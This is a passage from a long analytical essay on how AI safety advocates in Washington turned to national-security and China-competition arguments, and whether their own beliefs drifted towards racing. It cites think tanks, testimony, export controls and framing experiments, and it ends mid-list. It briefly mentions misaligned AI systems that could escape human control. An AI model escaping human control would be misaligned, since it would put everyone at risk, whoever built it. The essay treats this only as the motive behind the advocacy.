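# National-security arguments and belief change among AI safety advocates in Washington

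## AI safety advocates, national-security arguments and what belief drift would mean

AI safety advocates are the researchers, think tanks, funders and campaign groups who work on AI policy mainly because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In Washington, some of them have argued for their policies in terms of national security and competition with China. Did changing their argument gain them anything? And after years of telling officials that the United States must stay ahead, did they come to believe it more strongly themselves? If so, a movement that set out to make AI development more careful could end up helping to speed it up.

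### Who the advocates are

Many AI safety advocates have ties to effective altruism, a loosely defined movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In *Effective Altruism*, an AFP explainer published by The Standard, the philosopher Richard Chappell, a proponent of the movement, names its three big causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. Concern about AI developed within the catastrophic-risk cause.

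Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces the AI safety world to two networks. One formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The other formed around Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official grant focus in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into the field. It also funds Justen's employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, eminent AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio lent their support, and advocates' worries grew to include mass job loss and the concentration of power. So effective altruism is a common background among advocates, but plenty of them have no connection with it.

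The AI safety community working on federal policy is small. Leicht's *The Flood* describes it as a handful of advocacy organisations, "largely monopolised by a narrow strand of tactical thinking". If he is right, a change of mind among a few dozen people could look from outside like a change in the whole movement. Some groups also keep their donors private, which makes it harder to judge why they argue as they do. Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that the Secure AI Project, which lobbies for state laws and is led by an Open Philanthropy veteran, does not publish its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calls for the movement's election-spending groups to be more open.

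Statements about China by executives at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are weaker evidence of what AI safety advocates in general believe than the same statements from a non-profit researcher would be, because Anthropic sells frontier AI and stands to gain when Washington holds back Chinese competitors. The company also has ties to AI safety advocates. Senior staff left OpenAI to found it in 2021, reportedly over safety. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of effective altruism, though many people close to him are.

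### An uneasy fit with rivalry between states

AI safety advocates originally worried about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and about misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen. These worries had little to do with rivalry between countries. A misaligned system that escapes human control is equally dangerous to Americans whether a company in California or Hangzhou built it. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which the heads of leading AI companies signed, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it named no adversary. On this view, a contest between states is itself dangerous because it gives each side a reason to skip tests that would slow it down.

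Concerns about AI safety and national security can be connected, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and test, and the harm from misuse depends partly on who holds the technology. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, general worry about misuse turned, from 2021–2022, into worry that China in particular might misuse AI or gain "unspecified advantages" by being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). US policy came to combine support for American developers with an effort to slow China down, beginning with the October 2022 export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

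### Two arguments under one name

People use the phrase "national-security framing" for two arguments. The security-risk argument is that AI itself endangers national security, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. An advocate making this argument might say, "Congress should require tests of the most capable models, because one of them could help a terrorist make a pathogen." The competition argument is that a policy is needed because the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. An advocate making that argument might say, "Congress should keep advanced chips out of China, because otherwise Chinese companies will overtake ours."

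Only the competition argument supports racing, which means speeding up one's own AI development to stay ahead of a rival, with somewhat less caution. Building a model a year sooner seems to help if the danger is that a rival will build it first, but it doesn't help if the danger is that the model can design pathogens. Anthropic uses the competition argument in its scenarios for 2028, where it writes that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment".

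The choice of argument may affect policy as well as tone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, reason that a government which treats AI-assisted bioweapons as a national threat might require safeguards from its AI developers, and that those safeguards would protect other countries too. They add that states began dismantling their biological weapons programmes out of national self-interest and only afterwards negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, so a national argument can make an international one easier to advance. But they expect less caution and poorer prospects for agreement where governments care most about beating a rival to transformative AI. They argue from cases and theory and did not measure the effect.

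A person's support for a policy does not show which argument for it they believe. A legislator may support a rule requiring AI companies to guard their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, so that China cannot copy the model, while a safety researcher may support it so that nobody can. Slogans show even less, because people use the same one to defend opposite policies. Justen points out that safety proponents have defended regulation by arguing that it builds trust, speeds adoption and so helps beat China, while the "Tech Right", the investors and officials who oppose regulation, want companies left alone for the same stated purpose. Safety proponents would also deny chips to China, while the Tech Right would sell them freely, and both say this would help beat China.

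Some of this is strategic framing, which means choosing an argument because it will move the audience, whether or not it is the speaker's own main reason. A milder habit is audience tuning, which means adjusting a message to fit what the listener already thinks. For example, an advocate might open with China before a defence committee and with child safety before parents. Neither has to involve lying, because someone can sincerely think that chip controls help the United States compete and still support them mainly for another reason.

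### Securitisation theory and its limit

International relations scholars explain arguments of this kind with securitisation theory. As Léonard and Kaunert summarise it, an issue becomes a security issue when an actor presents it as an existential threat and the audience accepts that presentation. This can happen whether or not the threat is real. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, likewise treat security as a status that people construct rather than an objective condition. An actor who persuades the audience gains permission to go beyond normal politics, with secrecy, emergency powers or sudden large budgets.

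Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American documents and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and news outlets. They tagged passages with thirty codes, counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, and then read the passages. They found two styles in the government texts. In the threat-based style, the speaker names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional measures. In the risk-based style, the speaker describes diffuse future harms and proposes to manage them by regulation. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. The "militarization" code made up 10.67% of the report's codings and 1.60% of those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while the "regulation" code made up 3.34% of the report's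 codings and 20.32% of the order's.

The researchers also asked who was supposed to be in danger, the nation or humanity. Most of the technical groups spoke of humanity, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* of a free world under threat from rivals such as China. These categories are the closest published match to the security-risk and competition arguments, but the fit is loose because the researchers class the 2023 extinction statement as threat-based although it names no enemy state. Because the researchers selected the 25 texts themselves, the study shows the range of ways people talk about AI and security but cannot show how common each one is.

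A more basic limit of securitisation theory is that it deliberately sets aside what people believe. Floyd (2010), in *A revised securitisation theory*, quotes Ole Wæver, one of the theory's founders, as saying he was interested in "neither what individual decision makers really believe" nor what a population believes, but in the codes people use with one another. Floyd thinks he gave up too much. She separates intentions, which are a person's aims, from motives, which determine those aims. Nobody can be sure why Al Gore came to care about the environment rather than, say, economic issues, but an analyst can know what he was aiming at when he presented it as a security issue. Applied to AI, her distinction means that a careful reader of an organisation's papers could establish that its arguments moved from extinction to China, and probably which policy it was after, but not whether its staff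 believe what they wrote.

### Five claims that can come apart

"Hawkish" means favouring confrontation or dominance over negotiation with China. The word covers several beliefs, and a person can hold some without the others, so it is not enough to ask whether an advocate has become hawkish. The five claims below are a working scale made for this question, not an established survey instrument.

1. China could catch up with the United States in AI.
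2. Denying China advanced chips lowers risk.
3. The United States should keep a lead.
4. The United States should speed up its own development to keep that lead.
5. No agreement with Beijing is worth pursuing.

Claims 1 and 2 are about how the world works, and the rest are about what to do. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also criticised the Biden administration for doing too little to extend the American lead. These statements amount to claims 1, 2 and 3, and someone could make them without accepting claim 4.

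Some people accept claim 2 and openly reject claim 4. One example is Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he supports stronger export controls and a crackdown on chip smuggling. He argues that the controls would improve the American negotiating position if Washington ever wanted an AI treaty with China. He also says that the AI race must slow down while models are around the human level.

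Amodei holds a similar position, accepting claims 2 and 3 but arguing against 4 and 5. In his September 2026 essay, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he asks companies to give safety work time to catch up with capabilities and proposes that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backs restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment.

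A country may not have to race to keep its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American work, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose that following American work saves them six months. If American companies then delay the release of each new model by six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of access to new models they could learn from, and the gap stays roughly the same. Cutting the computing power that American companies may use would reduce the lead, but the article judges that it probably would not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, with many caveats, but they are enough to show that claim 4 does not automatically follow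 from claim 3.

Nor does everyone accept the claims in order. Justen describes the Tech Right as accepting claims 3 and 4 but rejecting claim 2, because it wants American chips sold widely. Support for export controls is therefore a poor sign that an advocate has turned hawkish. Accepting claims 4 and 5 is a better sign, because they conflict most directly with the original worry.

### What would count as belief drift

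Belief drift is a gradual shift in people's private beliefs towards what they have been arguing in public. Suppose that in 2022 an analyst accepts claims 1 and 2 and rejects claim 4. She spends four years telling congressional staff that chip controls will keep America ahead, and in 2026 she tells a hearing that the country must build faster. Several histories could have led to this testimony, so it doesn't establish that her beliefs drifted.

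She may have talked herself into it. Self-persuasion is a change in one's own belief caused by arguing for a position to others, and psychologists have tested for it in laboratory experiments. It is one possible cause of belief drift, but spending time with hawkish colleagues could produce the same drift even if she never argued for the position. Or her private view may not have changed at all. In preference falsification, a person publicly states a view she does not hold because of social or professional pressure, such as the fear that officials will stop inviting her. She might also be caught in rhetorical entrapment, which means being held to an argument one has used in public, whether or not one believes it. After saying for years that staying ahead is what matters, she has little to say when a senator asks why she will not support a bill to speed up American AI.

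An advocate whose beliefs change may have learned something new. After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American frontier models in some respects and at lower cost, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Critics may dispute the inference, but an advocate who moved in the same direction that week could have been responding to the news, without being influenced by her own years of arguing.

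An organisation's average view can also change through turnover, when new members replace old ones and nobody changes their mind. Suppose three of a think tank's ten staff accept claim 4. If two sceptics leave and are replaced by two former defence officials who accept it, support rises from 30% to 50%.

Good evidence of drift would have to rule these histories out. Researchers would need to follow the same people, since group averages can also change through turnover. They would record advocates' views before the advocates began making the competition argument and again some years later, because people asked today what they believed in 2022 may misremember it, possibly as closer to what they think now. They would also compare public statements with answers given in private, ideally anonymously, because public statements that harden while private answers stay the same indicate pressure or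 tactics. The questions would ask for a degree of confidence in each of the five claims separately, because a yes-or-no question would miss substantial drift such as a move from 10% to 40% on claim 4.

Even all of that would show only that advocates' beliefs had drifted, not that they had persuaded themselves by making the national-security argument. To identify the cause, researchers would need to compare them with people who started with similar views, read the same news about Chinese AI and moved in similar circles, but did not spend those years making the argument. If both groups' views changed equally, making the argument probably did not cause the change. No published study appears to have followed AI safety advocates in this way.

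## How the case put to Washington changed: published documents

Testimony, policy briefs and grant announcements have names and dates, so they are the best record of when AI safety advocates began to use competition with China as an argument. Researchers with close ties to the AI safety community were already making this argument to the Commerce Department in January 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT appeared, so the record does not show a simple shift from arguments about extinction to arguments about China.

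### A think tank for the security establishment

These researchers worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy launched in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years. In *Georgetown University* (2019), its page explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that national-security policymakers often pay too much attention to technological superiority. It argued that being ahead does not prevent accidents or what it called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than from any one part, such as an arms race or pressure to strike first. The "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make both dangers much worse. Open Philanthropy said it shared this view with *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for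 a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington. So CSET's main funder started out close to rejecting claim 4, that the United States should speed up its own development to keep its lead.

CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Before recommending the grant, Open Philanthropy talked to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking and concluded that they found him credible. It also thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and believed he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. The founding staff included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy deliberately picked people whom security officials would listen to, but not that anyone told CSET to argue about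 China. Open Philanthropy listed premature regulation and Matheny's possible departure among the grant's risks, but not the possibility that the centre would intensify the rivalry that Open Philanthropy worried about.

### The first case for controls

On 10 January 2019 Matheny answered a Commerce Department request for comments on export controls for emerging technologies. In his response, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), he warned of substantial risks to security "if democratic nations lose their current lead in AI". His colleague Carrick Flynn used the same words thirteen months later in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

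The two men also agreed that controls should focus on the machines that make advanced chips rather than on the chips themselves. A country that cannot buy the chips will try to make its own, and it may succeed if it can still buy the machines. Both gave the example of the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. After US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used locally designed ones, and it was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years. Without the machines, a country has to keep buying chips from abroad, and its suppliers can still cut it off later. The machines are also easier to track than chips or software. Flynn put the combined market share of American, Japanese and Dutch firms at 94%, and the price of a single lithography unit, which prints circuit patterns onto chips, at $116 million.

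Both CSET papers therefore recommended controls on chip-making equipment and advised against broad controls on chips, which Flynn thought would work only once the equipment controls were in place. They also opposed controls on general-purpose AI software, arguing that these would hurt American companies and drive away foreign researchers. Software controls were under discussion at the time. In January 2020, the Trump administration announced that American companies would need a special licence to sell certain satellite-imagery software abroad (Bown 2020).

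Neither man argued from accidents or loss of control, although Open Philanthropy had funded the centre because of those dangers. Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical 2026 history. They may have left the subject out to suit their audience, or because Commerce had asked about export controls and not about what might go wrong inside a model. Either way, Matheny was already making the competition argument in CSET's first month, so years of repeating it cannot explain why he made it then.

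CSET's staff also argued against inflated views of Chinese AI. In his 2019 letter, Matheny expected the American lead to last because the strongest universities and companies drew talent from around the world. Flynn wrote that "AI leadership is America's to lose". In September 2020, Matheny told the House Budget Committee that the United States led the world in AI by most measures and that "imitating China is not a winning strategy" (Matheny 2020, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*). He asked for easier immigration for scientists, cloud-computing credits for smaller companies, and federal money for safety research and testing. He also asked for allied countries to enforce joint controls on chip-making equipment, which is consistent with believing that China is behind and wanting to keep it there.

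Six months later another CSET researcher, Saif Khan, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a more pessimistic assessment. In *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*, Khan (2021) said that America's advantages might not last, because technology changes unpredictably and China was both acquiring foreign technology and investing in new approaches. He wanted tighter equipment controls. But he also said that AI systems are "fragile and error-prone", called for joint safety research with allies, and recommended looking for ways to work with China "to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom", citing a 2019 CSET paper on engaging rival powers about AI safety. Khan made both the competition and safety arguments in the same short statement, which doesn't fit a simple account of safety advocates replacing one with the other.

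The four CSET statements compare as follows on the five claims.

| | 1. China could catch up | 2. Denying chips lowers risk | 3. Keep a lead | 4. Speed up | 5. No agreement with Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, January 2019 | Unlikely for now | Equipment only | Yes | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Flynn, February 2020 | Possible if Washington harms its own industry | Equipment first | Yes | Not discussed | Not discussed |
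| Matheny, September 2020 | Warns against underestimating China | Equipment, with allies | Yes | More research funding, including for safety | Not discussed |
| Khan, March 2021 | Yes | Equipment, with allies | Yes | More research and chip manufacturing, including safety research | Rejected |

All four statements support claim 3. The estimate of China's prospects rises between 2019 and 2021, but only Matheny appears twice, and there were two years of news between the first statement and the last.

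The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the advisory body to which Congress had appointed Matheny, took a harder line. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. According to Transformer, the commission warned in its final report of March 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The spending increase is closer to claim 4 than anything in the CSET statements. But the commission was not an AI safety group, and its support for equipment controls did not depend on CSET's 2020 brief. By January 2020, according to Abdelhady, it had recommended unilateral and multilateral controls to protect American and allied advantages "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment".

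### From briefs to the October 2022 controls

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) is the fullest account of how the controls came about and draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra (who later testified for Anthropic) and other CSET alumni had joined the Biden administration, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. Officials told them as early as the presidential transition to start work on equipment controls. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, backed them, and several former officials name Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

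According to Lawfare, the rule of 7 October 2022 stopped Chinese buyers from getting the most advanced AI chips without a US licence, which officials would normally refuse, and stopped American firms from shipping certain chip-making machines to China. This went further than CSET's briefs. Matheny and Flynn had advised against broad chip controls, but the rule imposed them alongside the equipment controls. The White House also acted before Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023, although Matheny and Khan had asked for action with allies.

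The CSET alumni may have become more hawkish in office, but they could have reached the 2022 policy without changing their minds, because Flynn's reasoning already allowed for chip controls once equipment controls existed. Officials also had a new reason to hurry, because they wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire the H100, a much more powerful chip that Nvidia was about to put into full production.

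### Did effective altruists direct the policy?

In 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* made the much stronger claim that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, a think tank aligned with effective altruism. It also argued that effective altruists had used their White House access to push a hawkish agenda.

There is evidence for part of this. Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET between 2019 and 2021 total about $102 million. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the question. The Cairo Review also credits former CSET officials with heavily influencing Sullivan's thinking. In an interview published by The Cipher Brief (2024), Buchanan said the same people had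 written the administration's AI policy throughout, and he mentioned the chip controls among its work before ChatGPT.

The circle of people involved was also small. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), published by the Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the US government's tools for shaping AI development. Fischer, Leung and their co-authors, who included Khan, thanked Matheny, Flynn, Toner and Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy.

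But most of the regulatory tools already existed. The first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from supplying Huawei. It also blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of advanced chip-making machines. McGuire told The Wire China that his group had seen a chokepoint in the supply chain and that the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at Commerce under Biden, describes "a continuity of action between Trump One and Biden" in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*.

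The most senior officials gave reasons unrelated to AI accidents. In September 2022 Sullivan said of technologies such as semiconductors, "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Steinfeld (2025) quotes him saying that export controls can harm adversaries and "degrade their battlefield capabilities". Biden asked for narrow, tailored controls, but he told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general. Support for strict controls also extended well beyond the CSET alumni. According to one of The Wire China's sources, when Commerce later proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one already on the market there, the White House and the other three departments involved refused. Republicans in Congress wanted even tighter controls.

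Jacobin is right that people from CSET did much of the work, and the rule would probably have looked different without them. But "directed" is too strong, since a president and a national security adviser chose the policy for their own reasons and used legal tools that the previous administration had already tried. Having worked at CSET is weak evidence that someone was an effective altruist, because the centre recruited from the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Security Council as well as from Open Philanthropy. The officials' stated reasons do not settle what motivated the CSET alumni, because an official who privately feared misaligned AI would have had good reason to speak publicly about military advantage.

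### Catastrophe and survival in 2024

ChatGPT made it easier to talk to security officials about dangers from AI itself. In June 2024, CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis*, by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, made the security-risk argument at length. Drexel and Withers sorted crises by how well governments could cope. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable. An existential disaster would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They urged security officials to concentrate on catastrophes, which they considered nearer and less speculative, and which often resembled dangers the government already took seriously, such as biological attacks and nuclear escalation. They still listed misalignment and loss of control among other technical faults.

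Drexel and Withers called the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" perhaps the most underappreciated feature of these risks. They blamed the Communist Party's haste to develop AI, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of news about accidents. This argument is about accidents in Chinese laboratories, so a reader can accept it without believing that the United States should build faster. Of the five claims, Drexel and Withers accepted claim 3 and leaned towards claim 4, since they wanted the United States to keep pursuing AI ambitiously and warned officials not to "over-fixate on worst-case scenarios". They did not accept claim 5, and recommended international measures against catastrophes where appropriate.

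There is some evidence that Drexel and Withers set existential risk aside for strategic reasons. They wrote explicitly for national-security practitioners and remarked that discussing it provokes strong disagreement among experts. But they also had substantive reasons for setting it aside. Drexel's work focuses on competition between the United States and China, so there is no particular reason to think he used the China argument to serve another cause.

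Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published the same year, went much further than the CSET statements or the CNAS report, making claim 4 without qualification. As Transformer recounts, he treated AI as a decisive strategic technology, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to it, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a financial interest in the expansion he recommended. It also suggests that he believed at least some of what he wrote. But the fund depends on AI needing enormous amounts of power and hardware, and someone could believe that without caring which country wins.

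### After the Paris speech

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and reporters learned that the Trump administration was about to dismiss staff at the US AI Safety Institute.

A reporter asked AI safety groups how they saw the change for Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*. Varun Krovi, who directed the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the Action Fund, said chip export controls and federal support for domestic chip production would make AI safer. He called them concrete steps that "align with the administration's commitment to innovation". Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute mentioned a "strategic advantage over China" and "preventing catastrophic risks". Brad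 Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the dismissals in Axios, saying that losing so many technical staff would undermine "our ability to ensure America leads in AI".

Krovi's reply contrasts most sharply with an earlier text from the same organisation, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which named no country. Two years later, the organisation's advocacy arm was recommending claim 2 and explaining how well it suited the administration. Because Krovi mentioned the fit himself, his reply is better evidence of audience tuning than the choice of topic alone would be. But it is a short comment to a journalist in an unusually bad week, and it shows no change on claims 4 or 5. Colson's comment is closer to claim 3, but he was still concerned about catastrophic risk and hoped that the administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan would include strong measures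 against the most severe harms.

Both arguments also appeared in submissions to the government that spring. In March 2025, according to The Cairo Review, Anthropic asked the White House science office for robust ways to test how AI systems could affect national security, and for continued strict controls on chip exports to countries such as China. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI cited China in support of all its proposals, including looser copyright rules.

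The Center for AI Policy, which advocated rules against catastrophic risk, responded to the British institute's renaming in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It was willing to see the American institute change its name too, and thought fighting over words was a waste of time, but it objected to the narrower scope. Security usually implies an attacker, and the British institute had said it would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A malfunction in a model running a power grid has no perpetrator. The group compared focusing on misuse alone to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It endorsed none of the five claims about China, and said only that unreliable systems are worthless even in a geopolitical contest.

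The objection points to a weakness in the security-risk argument. Terrorism and hacking are easy to present as national-security threats, but accidental loss of control, the danger that brought many advocates into the field, is hard to present that way. An advocate who raises only the dangers officials already recognise may get action on bioweapons but none on misalignment.

### Evidence of deliberate framing

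*AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, a February 2025 essay by Leicht, a writer inside the debate, gives the most direct evidence that advocates chose their arguments strategically. He recalls that in 2023 politicians knew how little they understood about AI and welcomed experts who could explain it, so advocates were framing the issue "on a blank piece of paper". They presented it to conservatives as a matter of national security and to liberals as a way to rein in big technology companies. By 2025 this had stopped working, because Republicans had come to see AI safety as a Biden-era kind of regulation.

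Leicht reports a growing consensus that the movement should learn "to speak Republican", perhaps by calling its subject AI security. He thinks officials would see through it. If the new head of AI security brings Congress the same proposals he made last year as head of AI safety, Leicht argues, someone will ask what has changed, and "security sounds great to Republicans" is not an answer. He says advocates had already added secure data centres and hawkish export controls to their platform without removing its political baggage. He wants them to decide which old recommendations they would give up, and asks whether their worry about races between countries is compatible with the turn to security.

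A commenter on the essay agreed with Leicht that security is not the same as safety, and argued that the danger of AI slipping from human control "must be communicated differently". The commenter described safety as a moral question about the harm we might do to others, and security as a question about the harm that might come to us. In an age of realism, the commenter thought, only the question of security would bring states to cooperate. This advice is explicitly about how to communicate, although the commenter also seemed to think the security description accurate.

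Advocates had an obvious incentive to follow such advice. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, calling it an open secret in Washington. Not everyone close to the movement accepts this approach. In a 2026 history, Transformer criticized the story of a US–China race as overstated and possibly self-fulfilling. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also launched CSET.

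Leicht's account is credible because he sympathises with the cause and had little to gain by embarrassing it. But he describes a general practice and names no one who followed it. He also does not say whether the advocates who made national-security arguments thought those arguments were bad.

An organisation could also follow his advice and drop its opposition to racing only because its leaders thought that opposition limited what they could win. Its published positions would then move from rejecting claim 4 to silence or even support, which would look from outside like a change of mind.

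### What the writers believed

Three people who had held national-security posts have recently testified to Congress on AI, and much of what they said about chips is hard to distinguish from Khan's testimony of 2021. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and equipment were critical to American leadership in AI. In January 2026 Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned another House hearing against a "losing path" in the AI competition with China, in testimony published by FDD as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). That June, in *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that export controls were important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. A reader could not tell from the argument alone which of these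 speakers also feared misaligned AI.

Establishing what a writer originally believed is harder still. Matheny may have been convinced by 2018 that democracies should keep their lead in AI, and said so when the Commerce Department asked. He may have thought it true but secondary, and put it first because officials would listen. Or he may have had no firm view until he had to write the letter, and grown more certain afterwards. The letter would read the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need something he wrote or said before January 2019 to people he was not trying to persuade, and few advocates have published anything of that kind.

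## Whether security arguments won support: survey experiments and policy outcomes

Experiments can test the Washington belief that a proposal will succeed if it mentions China. Psychologists have tested similar claims about what persuades people on other political issues and, less often, on AI. But most of their subjects have been members of the public, while AI safety advocates were trying to persuade officials and legislators.

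### Arguing from the listener's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from the listener's values, even if the speaker doesn't share them. In one experiment, 306 American volunteers each read one of two short articles, assigned at random, in favour of high military spending. One argued that the armed forces help disadvantaged people overcome poverty, and the other that they unite the country and make it the greatest nation in the world. Liberals who read the poverty version supported military spending 0.52 points more on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.86) than liberals who read the patriotic version. Conservatives' support was about the same with either version. The poverty version seems to have worked by convincing liberals that the military makes society fairer.

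Few people appeal to their audience's values without prompting. The same researchers asked 93 liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and promised successful writers entry to a $50 prize draw. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, while 74% appealed to liberal ones. By that standard, AI safety advocates who talk to Republicans about national security are unusually attentive to their audience.

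Voelkel and Feinberg (2017), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, found a similar effect in the 2016 presidential election. Conservatives who read a case against Donald Trump based on loyalty supported him less than conservatives who read one based on fairness. However, *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* describes the earlier findings as mixed and reports an experiment in which liberals accepted arguments for liberal positions even when the wording appealed to conservative values. *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours* reports that some messages made people more willing to vote for a pro-refugee candidate. The messages did not change two other measures of attitudes or people's behavior.

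AI policy also differs from these experiments because people use the competition argument to support opposite policies, whereas both articles about the armed forces supported the same one. If an advocate persuades a senator with that argument, the senator may later cite it in favour of a bill the advocate opposes.

### When the audience resents the argument

Campaigners for climate policy had already hoped that national-security arguments would win over conservatives. In December 2010, researchers tested the idea on a nationally representative sample of 1,127 US residents. Each person read one news article of about 610 words that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. They then clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry.

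The security article produced the most anger and the least hope overall. People who doubted or dismissed climate change, about three in ten of the sample, reacted to it more angrily than to the other two. The two sentences that angered them most were both about national security. One cited a Pentagon review, and the other said that limiting global warming would also make America safer. They may have felt that someone was using a cause they cared about to sell them one they rejected, or just found the claims hard to believe. The researchers measured emotional reactions but did not measure whether anyone's support for climate policy fell.

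A senior official has voiced the same suspicion about AI. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as complaining at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Leicht had predicted four months earlier that officials would see through a change of label. Lutnick's remark shows that at least one official regarded national security as a cover for regulation, but it doesn't prove Leicht right about officials in general.

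### Messages about AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried arms-race messages on the American public in a survey published in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the results (GovAI is a research group that began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute). All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing else. The rest also read a short news article with one of these messages:

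- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
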